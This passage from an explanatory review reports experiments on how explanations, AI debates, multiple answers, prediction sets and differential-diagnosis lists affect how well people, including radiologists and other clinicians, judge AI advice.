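| Reasoning trace | p = 0.139 | p = 0.072 | p = 0.933 |
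| Summary of the trace | p = 0.474 | p = 0.702 | p = 0.420 |
| One-sided explanation | p = 0.017 | p = 0.114 | p = 0.464 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and two of the twelve comparisons meet that standard. People accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones, and they were more accurate with two-sided explanations than with none. Neither result would still be significant after a standard correction for making twelve comparisons.

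The regression's p-value for accuracy also looks too small, because the regression's range is narrower than so few judgments should allow. In a simpler comparison in the same appendix, two-sided explanations raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% range of −2.6 to 17.0, so the true effect could be zero.

The comparison between one-sided and two-sided explanations is better supported, because Si and colleagues found the same result with different people, models and questions. In both experiments, people who read both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read one side. They also accepted fewer right answers, although the drop in the exam-question study was small enough to be due to chance.

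### Debates between two models

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and respond to each other, and a person decides between them. Researchers developed debate to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They usually compare it with a single adviser that argues for one answer, which may be wrong. This is similar to comparing two-sided and one-sided explanations, except that the argument runs over several rounds.

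In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. Participants judged claims such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o argued from reference sources, and participants could question them. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after sessions with a single adviser.

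In the published breakdown, people ended up agreeing with the single adviser in about 84% of sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. That gives a d′, a measure of how well they told right advice from wrong, of 0.67 and a strong bias toward agreeing. About half of the advice was wrong, so someone with the same sensitivity and no bias would have been right about 63% of the time. People were right 70% of the time after debates, which suggests that hearing both sides improved their judgment as well as making them less ready to agree.

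The benefit of debate was clearest for people with mainstream views. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of the sessions with a single adviser, but in 8.6% of the debates. For people with sceptical views, final accuracy was 4.7 points higher after debates than after a single adviser, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Each person read a single debate, with three arguments of up to 100 words from each side. Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, while it went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

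This evidence is weaker than it looks. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, and the people who read debates began below that. A debate that only made them unsure would have raised their score towards 50%. Their final score came from fewer than 100 people, and by a simple test it is not clearly above 50% or above the score with a single adviser.

Having another model judge the arguments isn't a dependable alternative. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Carro and colleagues also describe mixed results from earlier experiments with people. Short debates did not help with questions about a text, but debates did better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. A debate may therefore help most when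 each side can present evidence the reviewer hasn't read, such as the schedule at the back of the café owner's lease.

### Arguments chosen to suit the reader's trust

Showing people objections to every answer makes them all more cautious, including those who already reject too many right answers. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried showing supporting arguments to people who had low trust in the AI and counter-arguments to people who had high trust.

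Each participant worked through 30 problems. They first answered each one alone, then saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final decision. After learning the correct answer, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task. For the next problem, a rating below 5 counted as low trust and a rating above 8 as high trust.

Some participants were university graduates, 30 in each experimental group, who answered two-option school science questions. Others were doctors, 20 in each group, who chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence. GPT-4o wrote the arguments.

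Doctors' trust in the AI affected whether they switched to its diagnosis. When the AI's diagnosis differed from a doctor's first answer and was wrong, doctors with high trust switched to it 26% of the time, compared with 8% for doctors with lower trust. When the AI's differing diagnosis was right, doctors with low trust did not switch 68% of the time, compared with 40% for doctors with higher trust.

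When users' trust in the AI was low, supporting arguments reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the version of the AI. When trust was high, counter-arguments reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. Final decisions became more accurate in both cases. Showing the arguments on every problem worked less well, and doctors who always saw supporting arguments made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none.

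Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. Anyone who saw a supporting argument had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause with no argument also reduced overreliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce underreliance when trust was low.

Srinivasan and Thomason then replaced the simulation with a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, for the science questions. Each group had 30 people, and the table covers problems where the AI disagreed with the person's first answer.

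| | No added argument | Argument chosen by trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

To produce an argument, the system ran the model ten times on each question and took the majority answer. The counter-argument came from a run that reached the other answer. If all ten runs agreed, there was no counter-argument, so people would get no warning if every run made the same mistake.

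Another limitation is that the comparison between the groups covers only moments when trust was low or high, and an argument on one problem may change a person's trust on the next. The people who still had low trust after seeing supporting arguments may therefore have differed from those with low trust in the other group.

A product would also need some way to know how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of earlier problems. One method updated a running score after each answer:

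new score = r × outcome + (1 − r) × old score

The outcome is +1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r sets how much the latest answer counts. If r is 0.3 and the score starts at 0, two right answers raise it to 0.51, and one wrong answer then lowers it to about 0.06. On new participants, this score had a correlation of 0.43 with the trust people reported, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best of the five methods had a correlation of 0.51, and none was good at identifying when trust was low or high. All five also required knowing whether earlier answers had been right, which a reviewer at work often doesn't find out.

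High trust is sometimes justified. If a model is right 95% of the time, a rule that shows counter-arguments whenever trust is high will mostly produce objections to right answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing people's trust with the AI's accuracy instead, but did not test this.

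## Experiments with several answers

Srinivasan and Thomason took their counter-arguments from runs in which the model had reached the other answer. A simpler approach is to show people the different answers themselves.

People want several answers for different reasons. The café owner might ask the same question about the lease five times to see whether the answers agree, though the owner can notice a conflict without knowing which answer is right. The owner might also ask for other readings of the clause, in case the first was wrong and another is right. Or, having decided to write to the leasing company, the owner might ask for three versions of the letter and send the one that sounds best, which is a matter of taste. A result about one of these uses may not hold for another.

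### Passages that disagree

Researchers asked ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) 20 questions about common misconceptions to find out how repeated answers differ. They repeated each question, rephrased it, and asked whether an answer was correct, then compared the responses in 60 pairs. In the most serious kind of inconsistency, the main answers differed. For example, one response named China as the large country that spent the most on international tourism, and another named the United States. In other pairs, the main answer was the same, but one response gave more supporting details, gave different details, or expanded on the same ones. The most common pattern was two responses with the same content in different words.

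The researchers then ran an experiment with 252 people and a single question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? They counted the United Kingdom as correct, an answer that only about a fifth of people in a pilot study knew or guessed. Participants first answered on their own, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant, each of up to 180 words and each naming either the United Kingdom or Germany. The researchers tested all 14 possible sequences of right and wrong passages, with 18 people for each. Participants then answered three comprehension questions, without looking anything up, and rated the AI's ability.

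Conflicting passages lowered people's opinion of the AI, whether they read two passages or three. On average, people scored about the same on comprehension whether their passages conflicted or agreed. Conflict appeared to raise scores only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including the share of passages that were correct. When they analysed the two-passage and three-passage groups separately, the benefit appeared only in the two-passage group.

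The adjustment can't cleanly separate conflict from correctness, because the passages in a set conflict unless all or none of them are correct. The researchers also graded the question about the main answer against the truth, so someone who accurately remembered a wrong passage was marked wrong. The comprehension score therefore partly measures whether people ended up with the right answer.

The researchers also counted how many people switched from their first answer to the AI's. If two out of three passages gave the same answer, the researchers treated it as the AI's answer. The table combines the counts for people who started with a right answer and saw a wrong one, or the reverse.

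| Passages | Right answer adopted | Wrong answer adopted | Sensitivity, d′ | Acceptance bias, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed (one, two or three passages) | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) | 0 | −1.62 |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0.07 | −0.52 |

When every passage agreed, people were as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. One dissenting passage made them less willing to follow the majority, but hardly any better at telling whether the majority was right. The numbers are small, and the table leaves out people who read two conflicting passages, because they had no majority to follow.

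The researchers think two passages helped most because a conflict between them made people read carefully without overloading them. One participant said the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". With three passages, many people sided with the majority and ignored a correct passage that was outnumbered, and the extra reading may have led them to skim. People were also more likely to get the main answer wrong if the first passage was wrong, perhaps because they anchored on what they read first.

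To estimate the effect of a model's accuracy, the researchers resampled their data as if the AI were right between 50% and 98% of the time. People who read two passages understood more than people who read one at every accuracy level, and their advantage grew as the AI became more accurate. Disagreement between passages can't explain that growth, because two passages from a very accurate AI nearly always agree. The growth might come from reading the same facts twice, or it might be chance, since the estimates at high accuracy depend mostly on the 18 people who read a single correct passage and the 18 who read two.

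The researchers recommended showing two answers from less accurate models, but only one from models that are right more than 90% of the time. They based this on one question about Nobel prizes, which is limited evidence for a general recommendation.

### Ten answers at once

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed people ten answers together to make a language model's randomness visible. Their 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, each considered one of four questions. Everyone saw GPT-4's responses in three forms: a single response, ten responses, and ten responses with similar sentences highlighted in the same colour. After each form, they filled in questionnaires about their workload, their trust in the AI (including its perceived reliability) and how human it seemed.

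The form of the responses had no significant overall effect on any of these ratings. Highlighting helped some people get through the text, but it did not measurably reduce the workload they reported. Swoopes and colleagues found the workload result suspicious because reading ten responses properly must take more effort than reading one. They suggest that participants may not have engaged fully with the extra text, or that the study was too small to detect the difference. The highlighting may also have created as much work as it saved.

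In interviews, people drew very different conclusions from variety in the answers. One of the four questions asked which of three women has an elder brother. Keira has a brother but is the eldest child in her family. Clarissa has a brother and Olive has a sister, and both women are the youngest in their families. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten responses printed in the paper begin by naming Keira, and some then contradict themselves. One participant who saw the conflicting answers decided that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Another rated the varied answers as very lifelike. Someone who had asked who invented the lightbulb took the variety as a sign that the model knew a lot.

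Agreement reassured participants more consistently. After ten matching answers on whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, one participant supposed that the model had a reliable source, and another would not have bothered to check Google. The model was right, but repeated runs often share an error. Swoopes and colleagues ask what happens if a model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one, and a vote on the opening sentences of their puzzle responses would have chosen Keira.

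A suitable tool makes it easier to read many responses. For *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who built or studied systems based on language models. All eight compared outputs by hand, often in spreadsheets, and one start-up founder had printed and read a thousand outputs. The researchers then built an interface that shows full responses, either side by side in a grid or with matching sentences grouped together. It can highlight exact matches, words that appear in only one response, or sentences that play a similar role in different responses. Swoopes and colleagues later used this last kind of highlighting.

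In a controlled study with 24 people and eight case studies, the interface let participants make some comparisons they had thought too difficult. People hesitated to look at many responses at once, but often became willing after trying the tool. In the controlled tasks, they used between 9 and 50 responses to rewrite an email or identify how models differed. Neither task required them to judge whether an answer was true. Highlighting can direct a reader to a sentence that appears in only one of ten replies about the lease, but if all ten leave out the Initial Term, there is no difference to highlight.

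### Prediction sets

An ordinary list of options gives no indication of how likely it is to include the right one. A prediction set does. It is a list produced by a classifier under a rule that includes the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The method for achieving this is called conformal prediction, and a simple version has four steps:

1. Collect examples with known answers, similar to the cases the classifier will meet in use. Suppose there are 99.
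2. Score each example as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. A high score means that the classifier gave the right answer a low probability.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of examples and α is the acceptable error rate. Here that is 100 × 0.9, or the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.85.
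4. For each new case, list every option whose score is below 0.85, which means every option with a probability above 15%.

If the classifier gives a photo probabilities of 90% for a mug, 6% for a bowl and 4% for a vase, the list contains only "mug". If a blurred photo gets 45% for a mug, 30% for a bowl, 18% for a vase and 7% for a jar, the list contains the first three. A longer list therefore means the classifier is less certain. The 90% rate is an average over all cases, so lists of a particular length, or for a particular kind of object, may include the right answer less often.

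*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 450 participants that tested whether this helps people. Participants identified everyday objects in photos shown for about a fifth of a second, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely options, and 50 saw a prediction set whose length varied. The researchers did not rank the options in the lists, but they told participants how often the lists contained the right answer.

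| Task | Model's top answer right | Right answer in top three | Right answer in prediction set | Average length of prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

People were significantly more accurate with prediction sets than with lists of three on every task. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with lists of three. Accuracy was significantly higher with lists of three than with no help for emotions and names, but not for objects. Prediction sets did not consistently make people faster.

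Much of the benefit came when the prediction set had only one option, which in effect gave people a single recommendation and a signal that the model was fairly sure. No group saw just the model's top answer, so the experiment can't show whether listing alternatives is better than giving one answer and a confidence level. For emotions and names, people with prediction sets were less accurate than the model's top answer alone. When the model was weak on a type of object, such as bandages or batteries, its sets tended to make people less accurate than they were without help.

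It is also unclear how well people noticed when a set left out the right answer. For emotions, they chose an option outside the set 8% of the time, about as often as the set was wrong, but these may not have been the same cases. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not fully defined. A 90% guarantee for a set of three options does not give the probability of each option, so the reader still needs some other reason to choose one.

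Asking a model for "three options" gives no such guarantee, because nobody has checked its lists against similar questions with known answers to see how often they include the right one. The list has three items because the user asked for three, so its length doesn't show how uncertain the model is. To get a real prediction set for the lease, the café owner would need a fixed list of possible readings and many similar clauses with settled meanings.

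### Answers from different models

Asking several models is another way to get alternatives, and some products now do this for the user. According to CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem*, Perplexity's tool sends a question to three models, and another model combines their replies into one answer that marks where they agree and differ. This model also resolves conflicts where it can, so some disagreements may disappear before the user can judge them.

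In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to panels of AI advisers. In the main part of the study, 260 people each made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. They answered alone, saw predictions and explanations from one, three or five advisers, and then gave a final answer. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

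With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. Accuracy on the reoffending task did not differ significantly. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

The table shows how often people with three advisers switched to the majority's prediction after starting with the opposite one.

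| Task | Panel | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Two against one | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Two against one | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Two against one | 37% | 35% |

As in the Nobel experiment, people were less willing to follow advice, right or wrong, when an adviser dissented. When the panel was unanimous, people were about as likely to give up a right answer as a wrong one, and on two tasks they were slightly more likely to give up a right one. Following a unanimous panel was still often sensible, because advisers who all agreed tended to be right. With five advisers, people's accuracy still improved after they saw a four-to-one split, but not after a three-to-two split, which left them less confident on two of the three tasks.

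Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4o worded their explanations. The researchers chose trees whose predictions varied from case to case. Leading chatbots make many of the same errors as one another, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than agreement among these trees, but people may find it just as convincing.

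*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment with real chatbots. It gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot whose first answer was right on three of them. Participants could also use search engines and other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. People who consulted more AI sources, including the summaries in search results, were more accurate overall. This link was statistically significant on the questions where the chatbot's first answer was right, but not on those where it was wrong. Consulting a second AI seems to have helped people accept right answers more than catch errors.

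Participants chose whether to consult another AI, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Yazan and colleagues also picked questions that chatbots tend to get wrong because sources conflict, and used a common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. Another AI tool could easily have repeated the mistake. Opening more ordinary web pages was not associated with higher accuracy either. Participants varied widely in how often they did this, with 82 opening ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never opening any.

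### Choosing by taste

Someone choosing between versions of an email can ignore most of these problems, because three models can share a blind spot and still produce one good draft. Gero and colleagues also describe writers combining parts of several responses, and designers looking through as many as 50 for ideas. More variety is useful here even if most responses are poor, because the user can recognise a good one on reading it.

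Personal advice is less straightforward because the question may have no objectively correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers on personal and moral questions, makes this point and cites earlier research in which people looked less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion. One participant in Swoopes and colleagues' study, who had asked about work-life balance, trusted ten answers more than one because "I can always find some information that I really approve of".

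Choosing the answer one prefers is reasonable for advice about hobbies but not for interpreting a contract. In the Nobel experiment, some people who noticed a conflict chose the passage that seemed more fluent or that matched what they already believed. A café owner who wants to leave a lease early and gets three interpretations of the relevant clause may likewise choose the one that allows it.

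## Experiments with doctors

Most people in the experiments so far had no special training in what they were judging. Doctors can compare a model's reasons for a diagnosis with their years of practice, which ought to make bad reasons easier to spot. They are also used to considering alternatives. They draw up a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, partly to avoid settling on one too early.

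### Step-by-step reasons and a ranked list

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared reasons with alternatives directly. In their preregistered experiment, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience each diagnosed 20 patients. For each patient they saw a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI scans, and they typed a diagnosis in their own words. One group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, which the researchers had produced with three prompts, given here in the paper's short form:

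- Plain diagnosis (24 doctors): "Diagnose the patient."
- Ranked list (30 doctors): "Diagnose the patient by listing and explaining diagnoses."
- Step-by-step reasoning (23 doctors): "Diagnose the patient and explain step-by-step."

The list contained five diagnoses, from most to least likely. The plain replies averaged 63 words, the lists 209 and the step-by-step replies 189.

One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a mass in the socket of an eye that had been blind for years, and more masses in her liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye. In the plain reply, GPT-4 diagnosed a cancer that had spread, probably from the eye and possibly a melanoma. In the step-by-step reply, it named melanoma of the eye and went through the findings that fitted this diagnosis. Its list of possible diagnoses began with "metastatic carcinoma" and continued with four other conditions, none of them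 melanoma.

| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Doctors' gain over no AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Ranked list | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Doctors who saw the reasoning were 9.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the list, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis. The 7.2-point difference only just reached statistical significance. Doctors rated the three kinds of advice about equally helpful.

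Spitzer and colleagues call the step-by-step reply a chain-of-thought explanation. But their printed example gives the diagnosis first and then the reasons, so it is closer to an after-the-fact explanation than to a reasoning model's trace. The result therefore doesn't conflict with *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), which argues that just giving doctors a model's reasoning traces is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. That argument is an inference. The study found no link between the model's confidence and its accuracy, but it didn't test doctors with and without traces.

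### Which errors the doctors caught

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helped because doctors could use it to judge whether to follow or overrule GPT-4. To examine this, they counted how often doctors gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, and split the cases by whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. When GPT-4 gave a list of diagnoses, the figures refer to the first one.

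| Advice | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, flawed explanation | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, flawed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, doctors who saw the list agreed with GPT-4 80.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% for doctors who saw the reasoning. But doctors who saw a plain diagnosis agreed with it 30.6% of the time, so the reasoning exposed errors no better than an answer with little or no explanation. LMU University Hospital's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a news article about the study, says step-by-step explanations made doctors more likely to recognise errors, which is true only in comparison with the list.

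Sensitivity (d′) followed the same pattern. By the usual formulas, it was about 1.9 with reasoning and 1.8 with a plain diagnosis, but at most about 0.8 with the list.

If doctors with reasoning caught no more errors than doctors with a plain diagnosis, something else must have made them more accurate. The published percentages imply that they followed about 92% of GPT-4's right diagnoses, compared with 89% in the plain group, and GPT-4 also gave them more right diagnoses to follow:

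- Reasoning: 80% right × 92% followed = about 74 correct diagnoses per 100 cases
- Plain diagnosis: 75% right × 89% followed = about 67 correct diagnoses per 100 cases

The 7-point difference is as large as the gap in accuracy between the two groups. If GPT-4 had been right 75% of the time with both prompts, the same habits would have produced a gap of only about 3 points.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so every group would also have done better by copying its answers. When GPT-4 listed five diagnoses, however, this comparison counts it as right if any of the five was correct.

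### How much depended on GPT-4's answers

With 20 cases, the difference between 75% and 80% is one patient. The researchers ran GPT-4 at a setting that lets its replies vary, so running the prompts again could have changed which prompt did best. They used an early 2024 version of GPT-4, and newer models' results may vary less from one prompt to another.

The prompts also led to errors on different patients. GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong for four patients in the step-by-step replies, five in the plain replies, and seven in the lists, counting only the first diagnosis in each list. The 80.0% and the 30.4% therefore come from different sets of cases, and radiologists might have made some of the lists' wrong first diagnoses even without GPT-4.

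Spitzer and colleagues tried to deal with this in two ways. They first kept only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, and the advantage of reasoning disappeared. Doctors with the list were right 95.8% of the time, those with reasoning 94.0%, those with a plain diagnosis 89.6% and those without AI 77.6%. However, these percentages fit only eight cases, and accuracy this high suggests that GPT-4 was right in all eight. If so, the comparison shows only that the formats work about equally well when the model is right, not how well doctors catch its errors.

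They also used all 20 cases in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Reasoning still had an advantage, with the odds of a correct diagnosis 2.8 times as high as with the list and 1.7 times as high as with a plain diagnosis. This is better evidence that the format mattered, but the adjustment doesn't account for some wrong diagnoses being much more tempting than others.

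A further check adjusted for the time doctors spent and the length of the text. Reasoning still did better than the list by 9.4 points, so the extra reading doesn't explain the list's poor result. A separate adjustment for the doctors' backgrounds is harder to use. The paper reports a non-significant difference of 3.9 points between reasoning and the list, but it also gives the same estimate for two different comparisons, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

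### Why doctors followed the list

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses narrows what doctors consider. A radiologist who sees the list may choose from it and not think of a sixth, much as people overlooked what was missing from a fault tree. Reasoning about one diagnosis leaves the doctor free to think of others when something doesn't fit.

The melanoma case shows how this could happen, and an older experiment offers some support. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), 22 doctors had two minutes to diagnose each of 16 written cases. Half of the doctors also saw ten suggestions from a diagnostic program that was not a language model. In the eight cases where the list lacked the right diagnosis, 56% of the diagnoses these doctors wrote down were on the list, about 15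 percentage points more than among doctors who hadn't seen it.

The list changed the doctors' later choices more than their first. Each doctor could name up to three diagnoses per case. Across all 16 cases, the list raised the overlap by 10.2 points for the first diagnosis and 18.6 points for the third. Most interns looked at the list right after reading the case, while most of the more experienced doctors came up with their own ideas first. Among the most senior doctors, the effect was under 10 points and not statistically significant.

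Narrowing can't fully explain Spitzer and colleagues' result, though. In the seven cases where the first of the five conditions was wrong, between 63% and 80% of doctors gave it, when they could have spread their choices across the list. The right diagnosis was second in three of those cases and never third, fourth or fifth, so a list of two would have contained it just as often.

Doctors usually overruled the plain diagnosis when it was wrong, even though it was a recommendation too, so treating the first entry as a recommendation may not be the whole explanation. The accompanying text may have made the difference. In the printed example, GPT-4 calls the first condition the best fit and gives a reason why each of the other four is less likely. This comparison could make the first diagnosis more convincing than it would be alone, particularly if the right diagnosis isn't among the other four.

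The paper is inconsistent about whether the list gave reasons for each diagnosis. In its discussion, it says the list gave no explicit reasoning for each option, and partly attributes the list's poor results to this. But when describing the experiment, it says each diagnosis came with a short justification, and the printed example has one for every entry. The experiment therefore compared a detailed case for one diagnosis with brief cases for and against five, rather than reasons with alternatives. Showing every group the same leading diagnosis and changing only the text around it would have separated the effects of reasons and alternatives.

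The students in Cohen and colleagues' study did much better with comments on every option. But the right answer was always among those options, whereas a radiologist has to consider conditions that nobody has listed.

Doctors can also follow wrong advice that contains no list. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists a single suggested rating for each of 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment were much better at resisting a wrong diagnosis given on its own, perhaps because they had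 not first seen a run of correct ones, or because they had to type a diagnosis themselves.

### Lists that add to a doctor's own

A list may be more useful for finding possibilities than for checking an answer. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested this with AMIE, a language model that Google adapted for diagnosis. Twenty doctors of internal medicine worked on 302 difficult published cases, with two doctors assigned to each case. Each doctor first wrote a list of up to ten diagnoses unaided, then revised it. Both could use internet search and other standard resources for the revision, and one could also use AMIE. The suggested opening question to AMIE asked for the ten most likely diagnoses "and why", so doctors could get reasons along with alternatives.

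| | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis anywhere on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Compared with search, AMIE clearly helped doctors include the right diagnosis somewhere on their lists, but hardly helped them put it first. Spitzer and colleagues asked doctors for one diagnosis, so the first column is the closer comparison with their study. On that measure, a list from a model added little in either study.

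In 73 cases, a doctor added the right diagnosis after using AMIE, and in 11 a doctor dropped it. With search, the numbers were 37 and 12, so AMIE didn't lead doctors to drop right diagnoses more often than search did. But the main score does not count wrong entries, and doctors wrote longer lists with AMIE (a median of eight diagnoses instead of six). McDuff and colleagues do not report how often doctors adopted AMIE's wrong suggestions. Specialists who reviewed the lists rated them as more appropriate after AMIE than after search, so at least some of the extra entries were probably reasonable.

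Some doctors said they had anchored on their own first lists, which may have made them less likely to adopt either AMIE's mistakes or its good ideas. They also noticed that their follow-up questions could lead AMIE towards conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

AMIE is now an old model. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3, which is also no longer new, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, about twice AMIE's rate. A doctor has less to gain from reading the rest of the list when the first entry is right that often.

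Lists may help doctors more with diseases they have rarely or never seen. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, built a model called RaDaR to suggest five possible diagnoses. In their randomised trial, which 76 doctors completed, those with RaDaR and internet search were 21.4 points more accurate than those with internet search alone, a much larger gain than the radiologists got from their lists. However, the trial had no group that saw a single diagnosis or a different kind of explanation, so the gain may have come from the model's knowledge and not from the list.

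The order in which doctor and model give their opinions can also affect how many new ideas the model offers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The clinicians either saw the AI's opinion first or gave their own first, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for clinicians with the usual resources. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, working together was not clearly better than using the AI alone.

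The AI was supposed to reason independently even when it went second. But The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it went first. A model's agreement is weak confirmation if it has already seen the doctor's opinion. For the same reason, the café owner would do better to ask for possible readings of the lease before suggesting one.

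### Explanations of a biased model

Before language models were common in medicine, researchers tested whether explanations would alert doctors to a faulty AI. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Each saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

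About half of the participants also saw explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes these as heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. For a biased model, the heatmap might highlight areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia.

| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
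|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the accuracy lost because of the biased model, with a 95% range from −2.7 to 7.2. That range is consistent with no effect but also with recovering more than half the loss, so the experiment doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless.

These explanations contained the clue a checker needed, but using it took several steps. A doctor had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density reflects age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. Even then, the doctor would know only that the model's reason was bad, so Fok and Weld's theory would predict little benefit. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain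 scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

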